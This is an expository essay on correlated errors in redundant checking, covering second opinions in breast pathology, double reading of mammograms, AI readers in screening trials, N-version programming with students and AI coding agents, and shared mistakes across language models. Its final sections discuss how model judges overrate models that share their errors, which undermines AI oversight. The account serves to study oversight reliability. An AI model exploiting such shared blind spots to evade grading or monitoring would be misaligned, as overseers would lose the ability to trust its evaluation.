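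A meeting can also catch invasion that a majority vote would miss. In one of the panel's cases, two of the three specialists at first missed a tiny area of invasion in a biopsy that was mostly DCIS, so a majority vote would have called it DCIS. When the three met, they confirmed that it was invasive, presumably because the third could show the others where to look.

### Twelve rules for getting a second opinion

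Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation*, used the same readings to simulate second opinions. They combined every possible trio of pathologists who had read the same slide, more than five million combinations in all. If the first two agreed, their diagnosis stood. If they disagreed, the third pathologist's reading broke the tie, and if all three differed, the middle diagnosis was used. The strategies differed in which biopsies got a second reading and in how experienced the readers were. An error here is a diagnosis that differs from the panel's.

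| Strategy | Error rate |
|---|---|
| One pathologist | 24.7% |
| Second opinion only if the first diagnosis is invasive cancer | 23.9% |
| Second opinion if the first pathologist wants one or a policy requires it | 19.2% |
| Second opinion on every biopsy | 18.1% |
| One pathologist who reads at least 10 breast biopsies a week | 21.5% |
| Second opinion on every biopsy, all readers with at least 10 a week | 14.3% |

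Six other strategies for choosing which biopsies to re-read gave error rates between 19.2% and 23.9%. The two remaining strategies started with less experienced pathologists, whose error rate was 26.4% when they worked alone. The largest improvement came when experienced pathologists checked their work.

A second opinion on every biopsy is expensive. Two pathologists disagreed about 30% of the time, so 100 biopsies would need 100 second readings and about 30 third readings. These 130 extra readings would remove between six and seven errors, or about one error per 20 readings.

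About two-thirds of American pathology laboratories have a policy on second opinions, and most of those policies require one for a new diagnosis of invasive cancer. This was the only strategy in the simulation that did not significantly reduce errors. Pathologists already agree about invasive cancer, and a second reading can't catch a cancer that the first pathologist missed if it is required only when she diagnoses cancer. The requirement may still be worth having, because a false diagnosis of cancer does so much harm.

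Letting pathologists choose which readings get a second opinion works much better. They wanted one on 35% of readings, and their own diagnoses matched the panel's in 63% of those, compared with 82% of the rest. So they had some idea of when they might be wrong, though they also differed from the panel on nearly one in five of the readings for which they didn't want a second opinion.

In the simulation, a single pathologist gave too serious a diagnosis in 12.9% of readings of benign biopsies. Getting a second opinion whenever the first pathologist reported atypia or worse reduced this to 6.0%. If the pathologists had erred independently, it would have fallen to 3.1%, because the second and third readers would both have seen benign tissue in three-quarters of the cases that the first got wrong. The later readers overturned only about half of these errors because some benign slides look abnormal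 to many pathologists, and another reader is likely to repeat the mistake.

Across the whole set, a second opinion on every biopsy would have cut the error rate from 24.7% to about 14% if errors had been independent within each of the four diagnoses. The rate fell only to 18.1%, because the same biopsies tended to be difficult for different pathologists. This removed about 40% of the possible improvement.

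Disagreement with the panel remained highest for atypia. A single pathologist differed from the panel in 52% of readings, and the figure stayed above 34% under every second-opinion strategy. The first two pathologists disagreed about 56% of these biopsies, so a third often had to decide, and the third was no better at recognising atypia than they were. Even the diagnoses that matched the panel's were not necessarily correct. Second opinions raised agreement between final diagnoses from 70% to 79%, but greater agreement doesn't show that the diagnoses were more accurate.

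All the simulated readings were independent. About half of the pathologists said they usually hide their own diagnosis from the colleague they consult. For the other half, a real second opinion may therefore be less independent, and less useful, than the simulation suggests.

### Two readers for every mammogram

In double reading, two readers examine every mammogram and a rule settles their disagreements. European guidelines recommend it, while single reading is the norm in the United States, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. Screening found cancer in only 0.86% of the 1,119,191 English women studied by Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*.

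The simplest rule is to recall a woman if either reader wants to. This catches the most cancers, because a cancer is missed only if both readers miss it, but it also recalls every woman whom either reader flags by mistake. A programme could instead recall only the women whom both readers flag. Arbitration is a compromise in which a third reader or a small group decides the disputed cases. All the English centres used arbitration, 13 with a third reader and 33 with a group, and some also reviewed women whom both readers wanted to recall.

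The table compares the rules using English data on 382,490 women whose second reader could not see the first reader's decision. It gives results per 1,000 women. The rows for the first reader and for arbitration come directly from the records, and the other two are calculated from how much the readers overlapped.

| Rule | Women recalled | Cancers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader decides alone | 51 | 8.0 | 43 |
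| Both readers must want a recall | 31 | 7.7 | 24 |
| Arbitration when they disagree | 40 | 8.8 | 31 |
| Either reader can recall | 67 | at least 8.8 | about 58 |

Arbitration found more cancers than the first reader alone and caused fewer false alarms. As the coin-tossing example showed earlier, a second reader who is no better than the first can't achieve this alone. The gain comes from having someone look again at the few women the readers disagree about. The table can't show how many cancers the arbitrators missed, because women who aren't recalled don't have biopsies.

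*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* shows what a second reader adds without arbitration. In 99,013 Dutch screens, the first reader recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second reader recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer. The second reader's recalls produced about 6.5 false alarms per cancer found, compared with about 3.8 for the first reader's. The cancers that only the second reader found tended to be less aggressive in grade. Finding them early may spare a woman harsher treatment later, but some might never have harmed her.

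Both readers can also miss the same cancer. Researchers usually learn of this only when an interval cancer appears, meaning one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next is due. The 382,490 English women had 4,123 known cancers, including interval cancers over three years. The first reader missed 26% of these and the second 22%. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 6%. Screening missed about 19%, and in nearly all of those cases either neither reader had wanted a recall or the arbitrators had overruled the one who did. If both readers missed all of that 19%, the correlation between their errors was roughly 0.7.

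Most of this shared failure may come from cancers that can't be seen on the mammogram, rather than from carelessness. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They could see signs of cancer in only 37 (31%), even knowing that each woman had it. If the same share applies in England, excluding the invisible cancers lowers the error correlation to about 0.5. This adjustment is crude, but it suggests that readers also tend to overlook the same *visible* cancers. A second reading of the same image can't find the invisible ones, which would need a different test.

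### When the second reader has seen the first reading

A second reader who knows the first reader's decision may be swayed by it. Psychologists call this anchoring, and radiologists call the resulting mistake an alliterative error. The screening software hid the first reader's decision at some English centres but not at others, so Cooper and colleagues could compare the two groups.

When the first reader wanted a recall, the second reader disagreed 38.6% of the time without seeing that decision and 33.0% of the time after seeing it. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, seeing the decision made no difference. In those cases, the second reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screening about 2.3% of the time either way.

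If both readers want a recall, most centres recall the woman without arbitration, so a second reader who goes along with a false alarm prevents the arbitrators from catching it. In cases where the second reader could see the first reader's decision, first readers had wanted to recall 39,407 women. If the extra agreement was due to copying, about 2,200 of these women missed an arbitration they would otherwise have had.

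The final results fit this account. With hidden decisions, centres recalled 3.96% of women instead of 4.16%, and 22.1% of the recalled women had cancer instead of 20.6%. Screening found cancer in about the same share of women. But first readers also recalled fewer women at the centres that hid decisions, and the second reading can't have influenced them because it came later. Some of the difference is therefore probably due to the centres, which may have had better readers or different patients. Six centres used both methods, and a comparison within that group gave similar results, which somewhat strengthens the copying explanation.

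Dutch research reviewed by Cooper and colleagues found a larger effect when either reader could recall a patient. Double reading found 83% of cancers when the second reader didn't know the first reader's result and 76% when she did. There were also fewer interval cancers, 1.5 per 1,000 screens instead of 2.1, but the recall rate was higher, at 3.3% instead of 2.9%.

This result probably arose because second readers who saw that a colleague had found nothing were less willing to recall the woman on their own. Copying a colleague's recall can't explain it, because under the Dutch rule the woman is recalled anyway. The English data show no sign that second readers were reluctant to disagree. One possible reason, which neither study can test, is that English readers knew an arbitrator would look at the case, while a Dutch reader's objection alone was enough to bring the woman back for tests.

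Hiding the first reader's decision from the second is easy, but British screening software lets the second reader reveal it. A centre that wants independent readings may also have to stop second readers from doing so.

### An AI program as the second reader

Double reading requires twice as many readings from radiologists, who are in short supply in many countries. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether an AI program could take over much of the second reader's job. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial's design and the cancers found in it, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the interval cancers.

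Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious spots on the images for examinations scored 8 or higher.

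To limit anchoring, the researchers hid the program's marks at first and told radiologists to finish their own reading before turning them on. But the radiologists could see the risk score from the start, and they were told to recall the 1% of women with the highest scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. The program therefore informed their readings, more for some women than for others.

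| | Reading with AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers (calculated from the rates) | 82 | 93 |
| All known cancers | 420 | 355 |

The AI method removed one of the two human readers from most examinations, with impressive results. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group, and screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group. The number of false alarms was almost the same.

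The main question was whether more women would develop interval cancers with AI than with double reading. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 with double reading, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept a rate up to 20% higher with AI. The confidence interval extended to 18% higher, so AI narrowly met that standard. The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, since the difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance.

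Gommers and colleagues report that screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, a significant difference. These percentages are shares of known cancers, so they should be compared with care. Random assignment should have given the two groups nearly the same number of cancers, yet doctors knew of 65 more in the AI group. Unless chance explains the gap, the double-reading group must have had about 65 cancers that nobody had found yet.

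The AI group's screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared as interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed before the next screen. Some were probably dangerous cancers caught a round early, and others may have been growths that would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues argue for early detection, because most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the least aggressive kind of in situ cancer. The next screening round should help settle the question, because if AI caught cancers early, that round should find fewer in the AI group.

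In MASAI, the AI program sorted the examinations, showed radiologists where the risk was and marked suspicious spots. Any of these might explain the extra cancers found, and the trial can't separate their effects. A Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD used AI more like an independent reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the program read each mammogram without the radiologists seeing its result, and that any examination above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, one radiologist and the AI did as well as two radiologists, with fewer false alarms.

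### Do AI and radiologists miss the same cancers?

An AI reader adds most if it catches the cancers that radiologists miss. The best evidence comes from studies that cross-tabulate the AI's results with the radiologists'. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* did this for 454 South Korean cases in which a woman who had already had breast cancer developed a new one in the other breast.

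| | Radiologists found it | Radiologists missed it |
|---|---|---|
| AI found it | 205 | 66 |
| AI missed it | 38 | 145 |

The AI missed 40% of the cancers and the radiologists 46%. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed the same 85 or so cancers, or 19%. They actually both missed 145, or 32%, which gives an error correlation of about 0.54. That is lower than the 0.7 for the two English readers, but the comparison is loose because the women and the follow-up differed so much. The Korean women often had an ultrasound as well, which found cancers that the mammograms didn't show.

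*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* reports 148 cancers that radiologists had missed. An AI program that ruled out low-risk mammograms would have dismissed 82 of them too, but kept the other 66 for a radiologist to read. Those 66 women would benefit only if the radiologist found a cancer that radiologists had already missed once. The program would also have dismissed 141 cancers that radiologists had found, so it would be a useful addition to radiologists but a poor replacement for them.

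When AI and human readers differ, they seem to miss different kinds of cancer. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers that only one of them had caught. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those the human readers missed. These sizes are uncertain with so few cases, but readers who differ in this way would complement each other.

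Many of the cancers that both radiologists and AI miss are hard to see. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a study of 46 interval cancers, the AI gave 19 of the earlier images a low risk score. For 12 of those 19, radiologists who knew about the cancer still found no sign of it.

Studies that report only a risk score can also make AI look better than it is. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined 18 interval cancers in women who had had breast surgery or had biopsy markers in the breast. The program gave 10 of the cancers an intermediate or high score, but in seven of those it marked the wrong part of the breast, so it located only three of the 18.

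Newer versions of a program don't necessarily catch more of what radiologists miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1. The share of cancers found at screening that got the highest risk score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. The new version had mainly become better at agreeing with radiologists, so a hospital that tested it only on cancers its radiologists had already found would overestimate its improvement as a second reader.

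A correct AI warning helps only if the reader acts on it. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers missed a cancer in 45 of 1,760 readings. In 32 of those, the first reader had also missed it. In the other 13, the AI had marked the cancer, and the second reader had looked at the spot but dismissed it.

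## Software written by independent teams: the Knight–Leveson experiment

Two radiologists reading a mammogram see the same image, so they will miss some of the same cancers. Software seemed to offer a better chance of independence, because teams that never meet can each write a program from the same specification. In the late 1970s engineers proposed N-version programming, in which N such programs run on the same input and a voter compares their outputs and uses the majority's answer.

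If each of three programs fails on one input in 1,000, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about 3 inputs in a million. The vote would then be over 300 times as reliable as a single program.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes systems that already used two programs. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs kept differing. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways turned signals red when two programs gave different results. Both designs are safe when the results differ, but they offer no protection when both programs give the same wrong answer.

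Engineers also hoped to save on testing by running two programs on thousands of inputs and accepting any output that matched. Somebody suggested that hobbyists could supply the programs by mail order. All these plans assumed that programs fail independently, which nobody had properly tested. Researchers in two earlier experiments had assumed that matching outputs were correct, so they could not have detected cases where programs gave the same wrong answer.

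### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson had 27 students write the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program takes radar echoes as points on a plane, checks 15 conditions and determines whether to launch an interceptor missile. One condition concerns whether points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The students could use any reference books but were told not to discuss the project with each other.

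Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They used a different set of tests for each program, because the same set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on one million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs per input with those of a "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests. Any difference counted as a failure.

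The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, the average program failed on 702 inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656, or just under 1%. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 127 such inputs.

To test whether chance could explain the gap between the observed and expected counts, Knight and Leveson measured it in standard deviations. With 127 inputs expected, one standard deviation is about 11 inputs, so the observed count was about 100 standard deviations above the expected one. A gap of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. On two of the inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed at once.

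Voting would still have helped. The published counts of how many programs failed together imply that a vote among three programs would have failed, on average, on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with 702 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one in a million.

A very small error correlation caused this damage. For two of the 27 programs picked at random, ρ was about 0.02, compared with roughly 0.7 for the English mammogram readers. But when failures are rare, even a small correlation can make joint failures much more common. If the two programs failed independently, both would fail on about 0.5 inputs in a million, and the correlation adds about 12.5. If one program failed, the chance that the other failed too was 1.8%, compared with 0.07% on an ordinary input.

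### The mistakes they shared

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Others had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. This is true if the angle at one of the points is either 180 degrees or zero, and more than one student forgot the zero case.

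Programs that shared a mistake did not always fail on the same inputs. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it caused two or more of them to fail on the same input only eight times. The straight-line mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and all 37 were on inputs where the first program also failed. The effect of a mistake depends on the rest of the program, so counting shared mistakes is a poor way to measure error correlation.

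Programs written at different universities still failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, fewer than one shared failure would have been expected. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others.

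Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of the problem might be harder for everyone. When they asked the students which parts they found hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Knight and Leveson also suggested that testing may catch the unusual mistakes and miss the common ones. They did not blame the specification, which they had corrected after problems in an earlier experiment.

### Why separate work does not produce independent failures

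Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown mathematically why programmers who work separately should be expected to fail together. Take one input and let θ be the share of all programmers who would get it wrong. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both get this input wrong is θ × θ. To find how often both fail across all inputs, we average θ² over the inputs, and the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

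**Joint failure = mean(θ)² + variance(θ).**

The first term is the prediction under independence, and the second is zero only if every input is equally hard. Programmers can therefore fail independently on each input and still fail together more often overall than the first term alone would give, because they find the same inputs hard.

Suppose that 90% of inputs are easy, with θ = 0.001, and 10% are hard, with θ = 0.1. Out of 10,000 inputs, the average program fails on 109, of which 100 are hard. A second program has a one in ten chance of failing on each of those 100, so both fail on about 10 inputs. If the programs failed independently, both would fail on only 1.2, about an eighth as many.

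A vote among three such programs would fail on about 28 inputs in 10,000, a quarter of the rate for one program but eight times the 3.5 expected if the programs failed independently. The variance equals ρe(1 − e) in the earlier formula for joint error, so ρ is about 0.08 in this example.

Eckhardt and Lee showed how much this could add to the cost of a reliable system. In one of their hypothetical cases, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and 10% of programmers write programs that fail on the hardest inputs. If the programs failed independently, a vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but in their model it takes 17 programs.

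Adding programs can even make errors more likely. If 60% of programmers mishandle an input, a majority vote among three programs is wrong about 65% of the time, and a larger vote is wrong more often still. Majority votes in general help only on questions that most voters get right.

### Making the teams work differently

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, every programmer comes from the same population, so an input that is hard for one is hard for all. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered forced diversity, in which an organisation makes its teams use different methods. Each method then has its own θ for each input, and the variance in the formula becomes the covariance between the two θs. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two programs can in theory fail together less often than independent ones would.

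In the example above, let each method find 10% of inputs hard, but not necessarily the same 10%.

| Share of one method's hard inputs that are also hard for the other | Both programs fail, per million inputs |
|---|---|
| All | 1,001 |
| Half | 511 |
| One in ten | 119 |
| None | 21 |

Independent failures would also give 119. Forced diversity therefore does better than independence only if fewer than one in ten of the hard inputs are hard for both methods. If half are, two programs still fail together about four times too often, though less often than if both used the same method. Only testing can show whether two methods differ this much, and changing the programming language may not be enough if the difficulty lies in the geometry.

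### The argument with the critics

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to develop N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the experiment. They said that Knight and Leveson had used classroom programmers and a "casual programming process", that the programs were too small, and that testing had been inadequate. They argued that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. They cited their own study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which six teams removed 82 faults from their programs before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

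Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA study had counted identical faults and had not tested whether the programs failed independently. A voter compares outputs, so the relevant test is whether programs fail on the same inputs. In Knight and Leveson's own experiment, faults in apparently unrelated parts of two programs sometimes made both fail on the same inputs.

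The UCLA figures also give some support to the idea that testing leaves common mistakes behind. Before acceptance, 2 of the 82 faults (about 2%) formed an identical pair. Afterwards the researchers found 11 more faults, and 2 of those (18%) formed an identical pair. These numbers are too small to prove much, but *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the same problem in theory. Debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs less diverse.

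Knight and Leveson also disputed the claim that their programs had too little room to differ. Their six-page specification let the students choose the algorithms. The 64-page UCLA specification prescribed algorithms in detail, so the UCLA programs were probably more alike in design.

The best evidence against the critics is a NASA-led experiment in which four universities produced 20 programs by a method closely related to UCLA's. These programs also did not fail independently. Knight and Leveson cite the report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, as confirming their own result. John Kelly, one of the critics, had taken part in the experiment.

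The critics may still be right that a better process would reduce joint failures, but nobody had measured by how much. They were also right that student programs of a few hundred lines are a limited guide to aircraft software. Knight and Leveson accepted that their result might not extend to other programs. They said only that nobody should assume independent failures when calculating a critical system's reliability.

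That caution matters most for aircraft, where the usual standard is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. That is about 114,000 years, so no test of a single system can confirm such a rate directly. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at this level either. A later review, *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), found clear evidence that using different versions improves reliability to some extent, but no agreement on how much.

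### Programs written by AI agents

N-version programming was expensive because each extra version cost about as much as the first. AI coding agents have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used them to repeat the experiment with the original specification. They made 69 attempts, using combinations of five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust). Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on one million random inputs.

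More than half of the accepted programs (27) never failed, and the average program failed on 387 inputs, compared with 702 for the students' programs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115 predicted if failures were independent. The students' programs failed together about ten times as often as predicted. But this count is the same whether two programs fail on an input or fifteen do, so the gain from voting is a better comparison.

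| Programs | Failures of the average program, per million inputs | Failures of the average vote among three | Improvement from voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 by students (Knight and Leveson) | 702 | 37 | 19 times |
| 20 from four universities (NASA) | about 6,000 | about 200 | about 30 times |
| 48 by AI agents (Ron and colleagues) | 387 | 131 | 3 times |

Voting helped the AI-written programs much less because many of them failed on exactly the same inputs. Of the 210 possible pairs among the 21 programs that ever failed, 121 failed on identical sets of inputs. This is possible only if 16 of the programs shared one set of failures and two others shared another. Any vote among three programs that includes at least two of the 16 fails on every input in their shared set, and a quarter of all possible trios include at least two.

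Most of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, a program needs to find the smallest circle that contains them. Many of the programs instead used the circle that passes through all three points. When the points are nearly in a line, that circle can be far larger than the smallest one, so the program wrongly reports that the points don't fit. Programs in all three languages and from several companies' agents made this mistake.

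Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared failures to weaknesses in the specification. This seems right for a smaller group of faults, where the specification didn't say how to measure an angle and the two methods rounded differently. But the circle mistake looks more like the errors of 1986, when students also got geometry wrong that the specification had made clear. According to Ron and colleagues, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) had traced most of the students' joint failures to a few kinds of fault.

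Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with AI agents is useful. Voting helped, since 68% of trios never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. But none of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed, so using Codex alone would have done better than voting. Nobody could have known in advance that Codex would do best, and the ranking might change on another problem. The study covers only one specification, with one attempt per combination. The specification was published decades ago, so the models may have seen it, or solutions to it, in training.

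A developer with 48 cheap programs might do better to use them for testing than for voting. Whenever one of the 21 faulty programs failed, the 27 that never failed gave a different answer, so comparing all 48 would have exposed the circle mistake. Someone would have had to work out which answer was right only once, and could then have corrected every program that got it wrong.

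## How often language models make the same mistakes

When AI agents repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment, most of the programs that failed made the same geometry mistake. Multiple-choice tests can show whether language models share mistakes more generally, because hundreds of models have answered the same questions and the correct answers are known.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses data from two public leaderboards and a new test. The leaderboard run by HuggingFace, a company that hosts AI models, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford University's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042. For the new test, the researchers asked 20 models to rate how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand.

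Two good models give the same answer to most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. Helm questions have three wrong options, so two models choosing among these at random would match 33% of the time. The average pair matched 60% of the time. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

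These chance figures assume that every wrong option is equally tempting. Suppose instead that on each Helm question one wrong option attracts 75% of the mistaken answers and the other two share the rest. Two models that err independently would then match 59% of the time when both are wrong. The 60% could come from tempting options that mislead most models, much as hard inputs make separately written programs fail together. In that case, replacing the second model with another wouldn't help much.

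### Which models match most

Some pairs of models gave the same wrong answer far more often than others, so the questions can't be the whole explanation. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all the questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. Someone who asked one for a second opinion on the other's answer would learn almost nothing, even though the models come from different companies.

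On HuggingFace, two models from the same developer matched about 7 percentage points more often than two from different developers, and a shared base architecture (the underlying design of the model) added about 8 points. Two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 5 points more often than two of average accuracy. Accuracy mattered much more on Helm, where such a pair matched about 74% of the time instead of 60%, while sharing a developer added only 2 points.

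The résumé test shows how shared errors can make another opinion less useful. A job applicant rejected by one firm can apply to another, which may see something the first one missed. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were surely unsuitable and should have been turned down, but an applicant whom the models underrate can't escape the mistake by applying to more firms.

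### Wrong together, and wrong in the same way

The number of mistakes a second model would leave hidden depends on both the joint error and the share of joint errors in which the answers match. Two models could give the same answer on every question they both get wrong and still be a good combination, if they are rarely wrong on the same question.

Two wrong answers to a yes/no question always match, but wrong answers to a question with more options may differ. The earlier pair of experts were each wrong on 20% of questions and both wrong on 12% (ρ = 0.5). Suppose they are two models that, when both are wrong, give the same answer 60% of the time, which is the Helm average.

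| Result for 100 questions | Questions | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | agreement |
| One right, one wrong | 16 | disagreement |
| Both wrong, different answers | 4.8 | disagreement |
| Both wrong, same answer | 7.2 | agreement |

The user won't notice the 7.2 joint errors in which both models give the same wrong answer. If the models erred independently and chose among three wrong options at random, there would be 1.3 such errors. The other 4.8 joint errors at least show up as disagreements, but the user can't resolve them by choosing between the models, because both are wrong. These cases make up nearly a quarter of all disagreements (4.8 of 20.8).

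Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that takes account of both quantities. It is called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. It starts from how often two models give the same answer, right or wrong, and subtracts how often two independent models of the same accuracy would do so. The result is then divided by the most that could have been left over:

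**CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).**

In the example, the models agree on 79.2% of questions. Two independent models would both be right on 64% and would choose the same wrong option on 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3% and CAPA is 0.40. CAPA is lower than the error correlation of 0.5 because it counts different wrong answers as disagreement. Goel and colleagues also use the probability each model gives to every option, when available, so a model that narrowly prefers B to C counts as similar to one that narrowly prefers C to B.

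*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, counting only questions that at least one of them gets wrong. It also corrects for tempting wrong options by checking how often the other models in the study choose the same one.

| Measure | What it counts | Value in the example |
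|---|---|---|
| Error correlation (ρ) | being wrong on the same questions | 0.50 |
| Kim and colleagues | matching answers when both are wrong | 60% |
| CAPA | all matching answers, beyond chance | 0.40 |
| Tieman and Markou, before correction | matching wrong answers when at least one is wrong | 26% |

All four numbers describe the same two models, so figures from different studies can't be compared without checking which measure each one uses.

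Habits unrelated to knowledge can also affect measures of how often models make the same mistakes. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that, apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern in the errors of 24 models was a preference for certain answer letters. When he rotated the options, the errors followed the letter instead of the question. The pattern depended on one very small model, though, so it is unlikely to explain why the most accurate models share errors.

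### More accurate models, more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern using a different measure.

Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of why better models make more similar mistakes. Better models may have already learned the easy material, leaving them to miss mostly trick questions, very hard questions and questions with a mistake in the answer key. But Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. A plausible cause is that companies train their models on much the same text and in much the same way, but neither study could test this.

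This trend makes it harder for a user to choose a second model, because the most accurate one will make the fewest mistakes of its own but is also the most likely to repeat the first model's mistakes.

### When one model marks another

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, because human grading is slow and expensive. The grading model has no answer key, so it compares each answer with the one it would give. If both models make the same mistake, the grader marks the wrong answer as correct.

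Let the judge be right on 80% of questions, and let two wrong answers match 60% of the time. It marks three models:

| Model's true accuracy | Judge and model both wrong | Score the judge gives |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16% | 65.6% |
| 80% | 12% | 79.2% |
| 90% | 8% | 82.8% |

The judge scores the weakest model more than five points too high. The model loses marks where it is right and the judge is wrong (4% of questions), but gains more where both give the same wrong answer (9.6%). The judge scores the best model seven points too low, because it marks correct answers wrong when its own answer is wrong. A true gap of 30 points between the best and worst models shrinks to 17.

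If the judge and the weakest model made errors independently, and their wrong answers matched only by chance, the judge would score that model at about 51%, well below its true accuracy of 60%. So the inflation comes from shared errors. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern on Helm, using each company's best model as a judge. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

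Goel and colleagues tested judging more directly by having nine judges mark written answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions. They compared the marks with each model's score on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, which had an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

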